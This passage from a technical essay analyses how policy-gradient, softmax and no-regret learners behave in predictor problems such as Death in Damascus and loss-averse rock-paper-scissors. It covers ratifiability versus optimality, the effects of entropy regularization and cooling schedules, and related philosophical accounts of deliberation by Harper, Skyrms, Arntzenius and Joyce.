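| Policy | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | Value of a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) | 2.03 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

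Near uniform mixing, the learner's most common action is also the most valuable, so a slight preference for it will grow. Further from uniform mixing, that action loses its advantage and a different one becomes the best.

Their Theorem 6 proves that, with probability one, a learner's policy doesn't converge in this problem if the learner meets three conditions:

- It tries every action infinitely often.
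- It uses the same learning rate for every action.
- Near any limit that mixes actions, differences between their probabilities become arbitrarily large relative to differences between their estimates.

A softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero meets the last condition. The theorem also requires some randomness in the rewards, so that two estimates are never exactly equal. The only possible limit is uniform mixing, because any limit must be ratifiable. To converge there, the learner's estimates would have to become equal. But a small difference between two estimates produces a larger difference between their probabilities, and the rewards then widen the difference between the estimates on average.

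Here the frozen-predictor learner fails to reach a policy that is both ratifiable and optimal. Uniform mixing returns 2.03, the maximum of J, while any policy that gives some action a probability below 1/4 returns at most 1/3. Full-gradient ascent from nearby converges to uniform mixing, but the replicator equation moves away from it, with small deviations growing at a rate of about 1.53. A frozen-predictor learner can therefore stay at a ratifiable policy but may not return to it after a small disturbance.

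Bell and colleagues ran a softmax learner five times on loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The learner used the average of all past rewards as its estimates and a temperature of 1/log t in round t. Its probability of playing rock did not settle. They conjecture, but have not proved, that softmax learners with slowly falling temperatures never converge in this game.

They also ran an ε-greedy learner five times with ε = 0.01. The action it favoured kept changing, and each period lasted longer than the last because the estimates average over the whole past, and a longer history takes longer to overturn. As a result, even the share of rounds in which the learner had played rock kept rising and falling. Bell and colleagues believe that these shares never converge, but they haven't proved this either.

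### What action frequencies can converge to

If a learner's policy doesn't converge but the share of rounds in which it takes each action does, three further theorems restrict the values those shares can converge to. Bell and colleagues proved them for problems with one state and learners whose exploration fades to zero, so their policies are nearly pure in almost every round.

- By Theorem 7, all actions with a positive share must earn the same amount when the learner plays them for certain. Otherwise the learner's estimates would eventually rank one below another, and it would stop choosing the worse one.
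- By Theorem 8, if several actions have positive shares, each must have a rival that is worth at least as much when the learner plays that action for certain. Without such a rival, the learner would at some point stay with that action forever.
- Theorem 9 concerns an action that the learner tries infinitely often but whose share is zero. Let U be the common payoff from Theorem 7. The action must either be worth no more than U when the learner plays one of the positive-share actions for certain, or earn less than U when the learner plays it for certain. This assumes that the learner does nearly all its exploring of that action while it favours an action with a positive share.

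In symmetric Death in Damascus, equal shares satisfy the first two theorems. If the traveller always goes to one city, going there earns 0 and going to the other would earn 10.

A fee of 2 for fleeing changes the result. Always fleeing earns −2 while always staying earns 0, so by Theorem 7 the two cities can't both have positive shares. Theorem 9 rules out Aleppo as the only city with a positive share, because staying in Damascus would earn 10 if the traveller always fled, and would never earn less than −2. The traveller must therefore stay in Damascus in almost every round.

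Averaging past rewards can produce this outcome. While the learner favours Damascus, its rare visits to Aleppo earn about 8. These raise its estimate of Aleppo's reward until it starts to favour Aleppo. Each visit then earns about −2, so about four visits cancel the gain from one exploratory visit and return the estimate to zero. As exploration becomes rarer, so do all visits to Aleppo, and the average return falls to 0, far below the 4.00 of the ratifiable policy.

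### When a whole run is stable

If a learner never settles, the models it has deployed may still be stable when taken together. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider a lottery, like Mandal's, over all the models a learner has deployed. They call the lottery stable to within ε if no single model would have done better by more than ε, on average, against the same responses.

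In symmetric Death in Damascus, suppose a traveller alternates between always staying and always fleeing. Death foresees both policies, so the traveller dies every time and earns 0. But Death is in each city half the time, so any fixed policy would have earned an average of 5 against the same predictions. This gap of 5 means the alternation is far from stable. More generally, if the traveller's probability p of staying averages 1/2, the gap is 20 · Var(p), which is 2.52 for the alternation between 0.145 and 0.855.

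Farina and Perdomo proved that the gap shrinks to zero for any *no-regret* learner, meaning one whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, whatever losses it faces. This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the learner's latest model, so it also covers an environment that responds to the model. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about how smoothly or strongly the environment responds. Gradient descent is no-regret if the losses are convex and its steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t. Hedge with a large fixed step is not no-regret, so the two-policy cycle can persist.

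The theorem also determines where such a learner goes when fleeing costs 2. If the policies in a run average p̄, the gap is

20 · Var(p) + the largest value of (p′ − p̄)(8 − 20p̄) over fixed policies p′.

This gap is zero only if the traveller always flees with probability 0.40, the ratifiable policy. If he always uses the optimal probability of 0.45, the gap is 0.45, because staying in Damascus would have earned 4.5 instead of 4.05 against the same predictions. A no-regret learner therefore can't remain at the best policy. For gradient steps that treat each prediction as fixed, the expected gap is at most 18/√T after T rounds, or 0.18 after 10,000. The root-mean-square distance of the traveller's policies from 0.40 over those 10,000 rounds is then at most about 0.095.

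When Death always goes to the likelier city, the lottery between 0.5 and 0.501 described earlier is nearly stable, but no lottery is exactly stable. Whatever Death does, he spends at most half his time in one of the two cities, so always choosing that city would average at least 5. The traveller himself averages less than 5 unless he always uses p = 1/2. If he does, Death breaks every tie in favour of Damascus, and always fleeing would earn 10. Alternating between 1/2 − a and 1/2 + a averages only 10a less than the best fixed choice, so a learner that bounces around the peak in small steps is nearly stable and nearly optimal.

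Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that, for convex losses in general, lotteries with arbitrarily small gaps always exist, but an exactly stable one may not. Without convexity, even near-stability can be impossible, and in one of the paper's examples every lottery has a gap of at least 1/4. The traveller's problem meets the convexity condition because, with one state and a fixed prediction, his average payoff is linear in his probabilities.

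The guarantee weakens when actions affect later states. Mandal's rule for reaching local stability applies Hedge separately in each state, weighting each update by how often the current policy visits that state. The local gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the rule may not reach full stability.

Mandal's counterexample is a chain of H stages, and the agent earns a reward only if it survives them all. In one of two possible environments, action 1 is always safe and action 2 is fatal with probability 2ε. In the other, the actions swap roles. The agent always faces the environment in which its policy is less likely to survive.

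An agent can make each environment appear half the time by mixing almost evenly at every stage and alternating which action it slightly favours. Neither action then looks better at any stage. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the agent survives with probability about 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Against the same sequence of environments, an agent that always played action 1 would survive for certain half the time and with probability 0.8¹⁰ otherwise, an average of 0.55. This advantage comes from repeating the same action at every stage, so it doesn't show up when the actions are compared one stage at a time. Mandal proved that for every lottery in this problem, some fixed policy would do better against the environments that the lottery produces.

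## What does entropy regularization change?

Practitioners often add an entropy bonus to a learner's objective to keep its policy random, so that the learner keeps trying every action. The bonus can damp a cycle or keep a learner away from the corners where softmax policies stall. But it gives a frozen-predictor learner no information about how Death responds, and in some problems it makes the worst policy stable.

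### Where a regularized learner rests

A policy's entropy is H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero for a pure policy and log n for an even mixture of n actions. A regularized learner does gradient ascent on J(π) + τH(π), where the temperature τ sets the size of the entropy bonus. The derivative of τH with respect to π(a) is −τ log π(a) − τ. The constant term −τ is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare actions.

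A frozen-predictor learner therefore rests where, for every pair of actions,

q(a; π) − q(b; π) = τ log(π(a)/π(b)).

Equivalently, π(a) is proportional to exp(q(a; π)/τ). For a full-gradient learner, the left side also includes the difference between the two actions' prediction effects. In both cases the resting policy gives every action positive probability, because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero.

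Entropy regularization lets actions of different value have different probabilities at rest, so the frozen learner's resting point is generally only approximately ratifiable. With the prediction fixed, the resting policy π maximizes average reward plus τH(π), so it scores at least as high on that sum as any pure policy. No action's reward can therefore exceed the policy's average reward by more than τH(π), which is at most τ log n.

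Game theorists call this resting point a *quantal response equilibrium*. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) to model players who make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more expected payoff. Each player responds noisily to expected payoffs and assumes that the others do the same. With a sampling predictor, the other player is a copy of the agent. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in the exponential version, the equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as the noise goes to zero. For our learner, the corresponding limits are ratifiable policies.

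### The right answer by coincidence

In Death in Damascus with a fee of 2, the frozen learner is stationary where 8 − 20p = τ log(p/(1 − p)), and the full learner is stationary where 18 − 40p = τ log(p/(1 − p)). The returns below exclude the entropy bonus.

| τ | Frozen learner's p | Return | Full learner's p | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 4.000 | 0.450 | 4.050 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 4.028 | 0.455 | 4.050 |
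| 4.98 | 0.450 | 4.050 | 0.467 | 4.044 |
| 20 | 0.480 | 4.032 | 0.483 | 4.028 |

At τ = 1, the frozen learner values Damascus at 4.17 and Aleppo at 3.83, so it would still prefer Damascus after drawing Aleppo. At τ ≈ 4.98, it reaches the unregularized optimum and gets a slightly higher payoff than the full learner, because the entropy bonus has moved the full learner past that optimum.

The frozen learner hasn't learned how Death responds. Its gradient omits the prediction effect, 10 − 20p, which pulls p towards 1/2. Entropy pulls p in the same direction by adding about −4τ(p − 1/2) to the gradient near p = 1/2, which nearly equals the missing term when τ ≈ 5. If every payoff doubled and τ stayed at 4.98, the optimum would still be 0.45, but the learner would settle at about 0.433.

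No single temperature works across problems. In Bell and colleagues' quadratic-penalty problem, where a₁ is always worth 1 more than a₂, the frozen learner plays a₁ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)). This probability matches the optimum of 0.505 only at τ ≈ 50. The learner's reward is 0.30 at τ = 5 and −4.61 at τ = 1, which is still much better than −24 without entropy regularization.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the frozen learner doesn't reach the optimum at any temperature τ. For this learner, taking two boxes is always worth 5 more than taking one, so it takes one box with probability 1/(1 + e^(5/τ)), which is always below 1/2. The full learner takes one box with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5/τ)), which approaches 1 as τ approaches 0.

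### Value learners at a fixed temperature

The frozen learner has the same resting points as a value-based softmax learner with a fixed temperature τ. The softmax learner plays each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), and its estimates stop changing on average only when Q(a) = q(a; π). Substituting this into the policy gives π(a) proportional to exp(q(a; π)/τ), which is the frozen learner's condition.

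O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, derived this link from the other direction, for ordinary decision processes. They set the entropy-regularized policy gradient to zero and found that the policy must be a softmax over its own action values, with the weight of the entropy bonus as the temperature. Their update has no term for a predictor's response, so the same algebra applies to a single-state problem with a predictor.

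The two kinds of learner can even follow the same path. If all the estimates move towards the true values at one common rate, the logits θ(a) = Q(a)/τ change in proportion to

q(a; π) − τθ(a).

A natural-gradient learner with a frozen predictor and an entropy bonus follows the same equation, up to a constant shared by all the logits. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies this rule as a smooth form of Q-learning and describes the entropy term as memory loss. A logit would otherwise add up all past rewards, but the entropy term makes the influence of old rewards fade over a time of about 1/τ. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the action it has just taken, so its path can differ even though its resting points are the same.

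Bell and colleagues' theorem about ratifiable limits doesn't apply to a learner with a fixed temperature, because such a learner never becomes greedy. In the costly-flight problem at τ = 1, for example, a value learner can settle at 0.417, which is not ratifiable.

### Making the worst policy stable

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 10, uniform mixing earns −3, the lowest return of any policy. Without entropy regularization, learners move away from it both when the predictor is frozen and when they follow the full gradient. For natural-gradient learners, small deviations grow at a rate of 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the second. The frozen rate matches the general formula (l − w)/6, for a loss of l and a win of w, in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), which analyses the same game in a population.

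An entropy bonus subtracts τ from each rate. If the probability of action a deviates from 1/3 by a small amount v(a), log π(a) changes by about 3v(a), so the bonus opposes the deviation with a term of size 3τv(a). The natural-gradient rule multiplies this term by the probability, 1/3, which leaves τv(a). Uniform mixing therefore becomes stable above τ = 1.5 for the frozen learner and above τ = 3 for the full learner. With ordinary softmax updates, the rates are a third as large but the thresholds are the same.

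Being stable doesn't make uniform mixing the best regularized policy. The return in this game is 4.5Σπ(a)² − 4.5, so the regularized objective, apart from a constant, is

τ · [(β/2) Σπ(a)² + H(π)], with β = 9/τ.

The expression in brackets also describes the three-state mean-field Potts model, a physical model in which many particles each take one of three colours and tend to match. *Equi-Energy sampling does not converge rapidly on the mean-field Potts model* (Ebbers and Löwe, 2019) gives the model's critical value as β = 4 log 2, which corresponds to τ ≈ 3.25. At that temperature, uniform mixing ties with the policy (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and its two rearrangements, and it is the best regularized policy only at higher temperatures.

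| Temperature | Frozen learner near uniform mixing | Full learner near uniform mixing | Best regularized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Moves away | Moves away | Favours one action |
| 1.5 to 3 | Returns | Moves away | Favours one action |
| 3 to 3.25 | Returns | Returns | Favours one action |
| Above 3.25 | Returns | Returns | Uniform mixing |

Between 3 and 3.25, a full-gradient learner can get stuck at a local maximum that the entropy bonus creates. Noise may not help much there. Ebbers and Löwe proved that in the corresponding range of the Potts model, even a sampling method designed to jump between distant states can take time exponential in the number of particles.

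At temperatures between 1.5 and 3, the frozen learner settles at a point that is a local minimum of both the original return and the regularized objective. An engineer who saw the learner cycling could raise the temperature until it stopped, but the steady learner would then earn −3 per round. The unregularized learner never settles, but its average return approaches 0.

The same subtraction helps in Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem, where uniform mixing is the best policy. Small deviations from it grow at a rate of about 1.53 under a frozen predictor, so a temperature above that rate makes the optimum stable.

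### What happens as the temperature falls

When each action has a fixed average reward, lowering τ reduces the bias that regularization introduces. Mei and colleagues show that the best regularized policy is proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), where r(a) is the action's average reward, so it approaches the best unregularized policy as τ falls toward zero. They also prove that at a fixed τ, gradient ascent approaches the regularized optimum exponentially fast, whereas the unregularized learner's shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The entropy bonus keeps every probability above some positive level, so learning doesn't slow as it does near a corner.

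Mei and colleagues suggest either switching the bonus off after a first stage or shrinking it in proportion to 1/log t. They prove only partial results for the shrinking bonus, because the smallest probabilities then approach zero and the exponential guarantee no longer applies. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, with several states, even the optimal regularized policies have no general guarantee of converging as τ vanishes. It guarantees convergence by calculating action values at a temperature that falls faster than the policy's.

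When there is a predictor, lowering the temperature τ can lower the return. In the costly-flight problem, a frozen learner earns close to 4.00 at very high temperatures, 4.05 at τ ≈ 5, and 4.00 again as τ approaches zero. In the quadratic-penalty problem, cooling the learner from τ = 50 lowers its return from 0.50 to −24. In both cases, cooling removes the bias that keeps the learner away from the ratifiable policy, which isn't the best policy.

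Cooling can also start a cycle. In the loss-averse game, uniform mixing is the frozen learner's only resting point at every temperature. To see this, suppose rock is the most probable action. At rest, more probable actions must have higher values, so rock must be worth at least as much as paper. This requires s − 10p ≥ r − 10s, which makes scissors at least as probable as paper. Scissors must then be worth at least as much as paper, so p − 10r ≥ r − 10s. As r is the largest probability, this holds only if all three are equal.

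Below τ = 1.5, then, a continuous natural-gradient learner that starts anywhere else never settles at a point. Entropy also keeps it away from the edges of the triangle, so it must approach a closed loop. On the unregularized path, each stay near a corner lasted about ten times as long as the one before. The loop is better in one respect, because old rewards fade over a time of about 1/τ and so the stays can't lengthen without limit.

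Evolutionary models have similar loops. In *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, Hommes and Ochea (2012) found stable cycles in three-strategy games when a population moves towards a softmax response. They note that the replicator equation doesn't generally produce such cycles. In an example in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a cycle appears once the noise falls below about 0.07. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) studies mutation, which, like entropy, keeps rare strategies from disappearing. In one version of the model, the cycle grows as the mutation rate falls to zero, until it runs from corner to corner.

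### Cooling can choose between peaks

At high temperatures a learner often has a single resting point, and the policy it reaches after cooling depends on where that point moves as the temperature falls. For example, *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports that in simulations of Q-learning in large games, learners reached a unique resting point when they explored enough, but below a critical exploration rate there could be several resting points or occasional cycles.

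In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, where matching on a pays 2 and matching on b pays 1, a learner whose temperature τ is held fixed above about 0.32 has only one resting point, which favours a. If the learner starts above that temperature and cools slowly, it ends up always playing a and earning 2, whatever its initial policy, and so avoids the inferior peak of always playing b.

Now suppose that b pays 3 whatever the partner does, while a pays 4 if the partner also plays a and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of a, the frozen learner compares 4p with 3. High temperatures keep p near 1/2, so it prefers b. When cooled from above τ ≈ 0.28, it ends up always playing b and earning 3, even if it began by always playing a and earning 4. A full-gradient learner's slope is 8p − 3, which is positive at p = 1/2, so slow cooling from a high temperature leads it to always play a.

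Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, for any number M, a period of exploration can multiply the players' eventual payoffs by at least M in some games and divide them by at least M in others. The final temperature alone doesn't determine the outcome, because resting points can appear, merge or vanish as the temperature changes.

A full-gradient learner shows this dependence on history in the loss-averse game. As τ falls from a high value, the learner stays at uniform mixing until τ = 3. A small disturbance then sends it to a policy that plays one action with probability 0.81, and lowering τ further takes it to a pure optimum. If τ rises again, the learner returns to uniform mixing only at τ ≈ 3.28.

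### The cooling experiment

Bell and colleagues tested how slowly the temperature of a value-based softmax learner must fall for it to find a mixed policy. They used asymmetric Death in Damascus, the variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. The ratifiable policy in this variant, which is also the optimal one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3.

The temperature in round n was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. Each α that was a multiple of 0.025 got 20,000 runs, and each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55 got 510,000. A run counted as a success if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. Aleppo is worth 6.67 at the ratifiable policy but only 5 if the learner always goes there, so this threshold distinguishes success from getting stuck on Aleppo.

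The learner converged reliably when it cooled slowly enough. The curve of success rates against α had a kink at α = 0.5, which prompted many more trials just above that value. The kink kept appearing in such graphs, so it was judged not to be an artefact, but its cause remains unclear.

Fast cooling can fail because the learner may never correct an estimate that is too low. If it underestimates Damascus and so puts its value 1 below Aleppo's, it tries Damascus in round n with probability about exp(−n^α). At α = 0.5, this is already about two in a billion by round 400. The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite for every positive α, so even slow cooling of this form doesn't guarantee that the learner keeps exploring forever.

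The criterion applies to an estimate at one moment, so a run can meet it without having converged. Testing whether a cooling learner approaches the ratifiable policy or the optimal one requires a problem where the two differ, such as symmetric Death in Damascus with a fee of 2 for fleeing. In that problem, a learner that met the conditions of Bell and colleagues' theorem could converge only to the ratifiable probability of 0.40.

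### When is every stationary point optimal?

Chen and Huang use entropy for a different purpose. Their learner follows the full gradient, and they ask when the bonus is strong enough to rule out inferior stationary points. Let V(π) be the regularized return and G(π) the largest first-order gain available from π, which is zero exactly when π is stationary. Their gradient-dominance theorem states that for any two policies,

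V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + G(π₀)/D − (μ/2)‖π₁ − π₀‖².

Here D is a lower bound on how often every policy visits each state. The number μ equals Dτ/(1 − γ) minus penalties for how strongly and how unevenly the rewards and transitions respond to the policy. If μ is at least zero and π₀ is stationary, no other policy has a higher regularized return. If μ is positive, the optimum is unique.

The proof starts with a fixed environment and blends the visit frequencies of two policies. The entropy bonus makes the regularized return of the blend exceed the average of the two returns by an amount that grows with τ and with the squared distance between the policies. An environment that responds to the policy can reduce this surplus. The condition μ ≥ 0 ensures that some surplus remains, so if a better policy existed, there would be an uphill direction at π₀.

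With a single state and no future rewards, the condition becomes

τ ≥ S + 4ε√n,

where n is the number of actions, ε bounds how fast the rewards change with the policy and S bounds how fast that rate of change itself varies. Sampling predictors have S = 0, because action values are linear in the policy. In the loss-averse game ε is about 10.5, so the theorem requires τ to be at least about 73. At that temperature the optimum it guarantees is uniform mixing, which has the worst return in the original game.

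The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the loss-averse game, uniform mixing is the only stationary point once τ exceeds about 3.28. In the costly-flight problem, the return has a single peak even without entropy regularization, yet the theorem requires τ to be at least about 57. At that value, the regularized optimum is to flee with probability 0.4925, which earns 4.01 instead of 4.05.

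With several states, stronger entropy regularization may not be enough to satisfy the condition, because one of the penalties in μ also grows with the temperature τ. If the transitions respond too strongly to the policy, no temperature satisfies the condition. When μ is negative, the theorem still bounds a stationary policy's shortfall by |μ| times the number of states, but this bound can exceed the range of possible returns.

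### Finding the regularized optimum without a model

Chen and Huang's algorithm needs no model of how the environment responds. It is a *zeroth-order* method, meaning that it estimates slopes from measured returns alone, and it combines these estimates with a standard optimization method called Frank–Wolfe. Each iteration has three steps:

- Draw N random directions in which the changes in each state's probabilities sum to zero. For each direction u, measure the regularized returns of π + δu and π − δu, each in the environment that it induces, and combine the differences into a gradient estimate.
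- In each state, find the action with the largest entry in that estimate. Form a target policy that gives every other action a small probability Δ and gives this action the rest.
- Move the current policy a fraction β of the way to the target.

The minimum probability Δ is necessary because the slope of the entropy is unbounded as a probability approaches zero. Chen and Huang prove that every stationary policy gives each action at least some positive probability, so a small enough Δ excludes none of these policies.

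For the traveller at p = 0.40 with τ = 1, trials at 0.41 and 0.39 give a slope of about 2.4 in favour of fleeing. With β = 0.01, he moves to about 0.406. The frozen learner at the same temperature would settle at 0.417, but the traveller's trials include Death's response, so he continues towards 0.455.

If μ ≥ 0, the algorithm comes within ε of the best regularized return with high probability, where ε is now the chosen tolerance. This takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) policy evaluations. Chen and Huang describe this as the first polynomial-time guarantee of reaching a performatively optimal policy in reinforcement learning, and they extend it to the quadratic penalty that Mandal and colleagues used. In both cases, the guarantee is for the optimum of the regularized objective.

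Chen and Huang's experiment has five states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.5. Taking action a in state s earns π(a|s), the probability that the policy takes a in s, so the environment rewards predictability. The transitions also depend on the policy. They ran their method for 401 iterations with N = 1,000 and compared it with repeated retraining, which looks for the best regularized policy in the environment that the current policy induces. Both methods started from uniform mixing.

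Retraining never changed the starting policy. When the policy is uniform, every action earns 1/4, so the entropy bonus makes uniform mixing the best response to the environment it produces. Chen and Huang's method improved both the regularized and the unregularized return.

This comparison supports the theory less than it seems to. Swapping the names of the actions doesn't change the problem, so the full gradient at uniform mixing also favours no action, and a learner with exact full gradients would stay there too. Chen and Huang's method leaves uniform mixing because it always takes a step towards a nearly pure policy, even if only small errors determine which one.

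Uniform mixing is therefore stationary but not optimal, which the theorem rules out when μ ≥ 0. The formula confirms that μ is far below 0, because the penalty for the changing rewards is at least 80,000 and the entropy term is at most 2. The method succeeds here even though the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem. A better comparison would start away from uniform mixing and include an ordinary regularized policy gradient.

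The entropy bonus also reduces the reward that the optimal policy earns in this environment. The policy that maximizes the regularized objective plays one action with probability of about 0.92 in every state and earns a discounted total of 17.1, excluding the bonus. Always playing the same action earns 20, and uniform mixing earns 5.

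## Does an unratifiable optimum count against the policy or against ratifiability?

When fleeing costs 2, the best policy is to flee with probability 0.45, and a traveller who draws Aleppo could then gain 1 by staying in Damascus instead. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent would never choose an option with this property. Others think the mistake is to test options one act at a time, with the prediction held fixed.

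### Jeffrey's test and Harper's mixed acts

Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability in 1983 as an amendment to evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. In Newcomb's problem, that theory favours taking one box, because doing so is evidence that the box is full. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) explains that Jeffrey wanted agents to use the estimates they expect to have after deciding. Someone who has decided to take one box expects it to be full and would then rather take both, whereas someone who has decided to take both still prefers to take both.

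Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gave the test a causal form. An option is ratifiable if, assuming the agent has chosen it, no alternative has a higher causal expected utility. Harper's rule is to choose the best ratifiable option. If no option is ratifiable, the theory makes no recommendation. Harper argues that anyone who commits to an unratifiable option gains evidence that the commitment is a mistake.

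Neither pure choice in Death in Damascus is ratifiable, but Harper argues that a mixed act is, just as many games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. He assumes that Death can foresee which mixture the traveller chooses but not how the chance device will land.

Harper uses this to answer an objection from Reed Richter. Two partners expect to choose alike. Each gets 10 if both take the first option and 100 if they differ, but loses 1,000 if both take the second. Richter thinks the first option is obviously right, although it is unstable under causal decision theory. Harper replies that taking it with probability 0.924 is stable and earns 16.8 on average instead of 10. The payoff table is symmetric, so this ratifiable mixture is also the best policy.

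Harper's next example, which he takes from Skyrms, isn't symmetric. An agent picks one of three shells and keeps what is under it. A predictor has placed the money as follows:

| | Predicts shell 1 | Predicts shell 2 | Predicts shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure choice, and it pays ten cents. Harper recommends a ratifiable mixture of the other two shells, which he considers the intuitively rational choice. It picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and earns $73.33. If the predictor samples from the agent's policy, the agent can earn $82.59 by picking shell 2 with probability 13/27 and shell 3 otherwise. At that policy shell 2 is worth $108.52 and shell 3 only $58.52, so the agent would reject shell 3 after drawing it. Harper offers the example to make his ratifiability requirement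 look less radical, but here it costs the agent $9.26.

### Deliberation as a frozen gradient

An agent might also reach a mixture without choosing one. In Skyrms's account of deliberation, the agent starts with probabilities for her own acts, which also determine what she expects of the predictor. She calculates the value of each act, becomes more inclined towards the better ones, revises her expectations and calculates again. She stops when her probabilities no longer change. Harper reports one of Skyrms's rules for the size of each step:

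new P(a) = (k · P(a) + C(a)) / (k + Σ_b C(b)).

Here C(a) is the amount by which the value of act a exceeds the average under the current probabilities, or zero if it doesn't. A larger k makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the traveller with a fee of 2 starts with a 0.2 probability of fleeing, and k = 10. Staying is worth 2, fleeing is worth 6 and the average is 2.8, so C is 3.2 for fleeing and zero for staying. The new probability of fleeing is 5.2/13.2, or 0.394. The next step raises it to 0.398, and it approaches 0.40, the ratifiable policy. If he starts at the optimum of 0.45, the first step lowers the probability to 0.431, and it again approaches 0.40.

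Skyrms's deliberator is therefore a frozen-predictor learner whose steps occur during deliberation. Khan describes a continuous version, in which the probability of an act changes in proportion to its advantage over the other act. With two acts, that advantage is the frozen-predictor gradient. The deliberator updates his view of Death after each step but never considers that update when choosing the step.

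The resting point is easy to confuse with the optimum. In Khan's example, survival is worth 10, fleeing reduces the payoff by 1, and Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. She reports that deliberative versions of causal theory recommend fleeing with probability 0.474, and that deliberation rests where the two acts have equal value. But at 0.474, staying is worth 4.75 and fleeing 4.25. Their values are equal at 0.449. The mixture with the highest expected payoff is 0.474, if Death responds to the mixture but can't foresee which act it will produce.

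*[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus* was withdrawn after its author found a similar mistake in it. The calculation set the traveller's probabilities equal to Death's before differentiating the expected payoff, which leads to the optimum. Differentiating first holds Death's response fixed and leads to the ratifiable policy. For a life worth $1,000 and a fee of $1, the corrected post, *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one easy step*, gives a ratifiable probability of fleeing of 999/2000 and an optimal one of 999/4000.

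Khan asks whether deliberation can bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement. As an evidential deliberator learns about her own inclinations, her act gradually stops being evidence about the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, she ends up taking both boxes regardless of how this correlation disappears. In Death in Damascus, the outcome depends on how it disappears, and she often settles on a pure act, while the causal deliberator settles on a mixture.

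### What may an agent at rest do?

This kind of deliberation ends with probabilities, and philosophers disagree about what the agent should then do. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. In one of his examples, adapted from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. He thinks there is only a 1% chance of that, so pressing seems to be worth 8.9. But deciding to press would make him 90% sure that he is a psychopath, which would make pressing worth −89. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he isn't one and wishes he had decided to press.

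Arntzenius resolves this with *mixed decisions*, which he tentatively understands as states of belief. Someone makes a mixed decision by ending deliberation with certain probabilities for their own acts. His theory specifies which probabilities are rational but doesn't rate the acts themselves. He admits that this is odd, but he finds it less plausible to treat mixed decisions as settings of a chance device. People rarely have such a device, he says, and someone who had one would face a different problem, in which each setting was a separate act.

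A gradient learner does face that different problem, because it sets its own probabilities. But treating the setting as the act doesn't make the optimum acceptable to a causal theorist, because with the dial at 0.45 and Death's prediction fixed, the traveller would still gain by turning it to zero.

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, rejects the ban on foreseeable regret. He requires agents to act only on beliefs that reflect all the freely available evidence about what their acts would cause. A blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she already holds violates this requirement. So does an agent who ignores what her own inclinations reveal about the prediction. Once she has taken all this evidence into account, Joyce's agent is indifferent between her options and may choose either, even if she knows she will regret it. Plommer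 (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively sides with Joyce, arguing that Arntzenius's solution often relies on miscalculated expected utilities.

Joyce accepts some regret, but not the regret at the optimum of the costly-flight problem. The regret he accepts comes after the choice, when the traveller learns from his own act what Death has predicted. With a sampling predictor, the traveller learns nothing new by drawing Aleppo. At 0.45, he knows before he draws that staying is worth 1 more than fleeing, and Joyce requires him to choose the act with the higher value. Harper, Arntzenius and Joyce would all move him to 0.40.

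They may still differ about what he does there. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, distinguishes two readings of the final probabilities: the agent may pick any act that still has positive probability, or she performs each act with the probability she has assigned to it. This matters if Death responds to the traveller's actual habits. A traveller who always settles ties by staying at home will find Death in Damascus and earn nothing, while one who follows the mixture earns 4.00.

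### The argument for ratifiability

Applied to a traveller who follows the best policy and has just drawn Aleppo, the argument for ratifiability has five premises:

1. Death has already made his prediction, and nothing the traveller does now can change it.
2. The traveller knows his policy and his draw, and the draw tells him nothing more about the prediction.
3. Given what he knows, Damascus is worth 4.5 and Aleppo 3.5.
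4. A rational agent takes the action that is worth most given what he knows, with the prediction held fixed.
5. A policy is rational only if a rational agent would carry out every action it might select.

The first three follow from the description of the problem. Together with the fourth, they imply that the traveller should stay in Damascus. The fifth turns this verdict on an act into a verdict on the policy.

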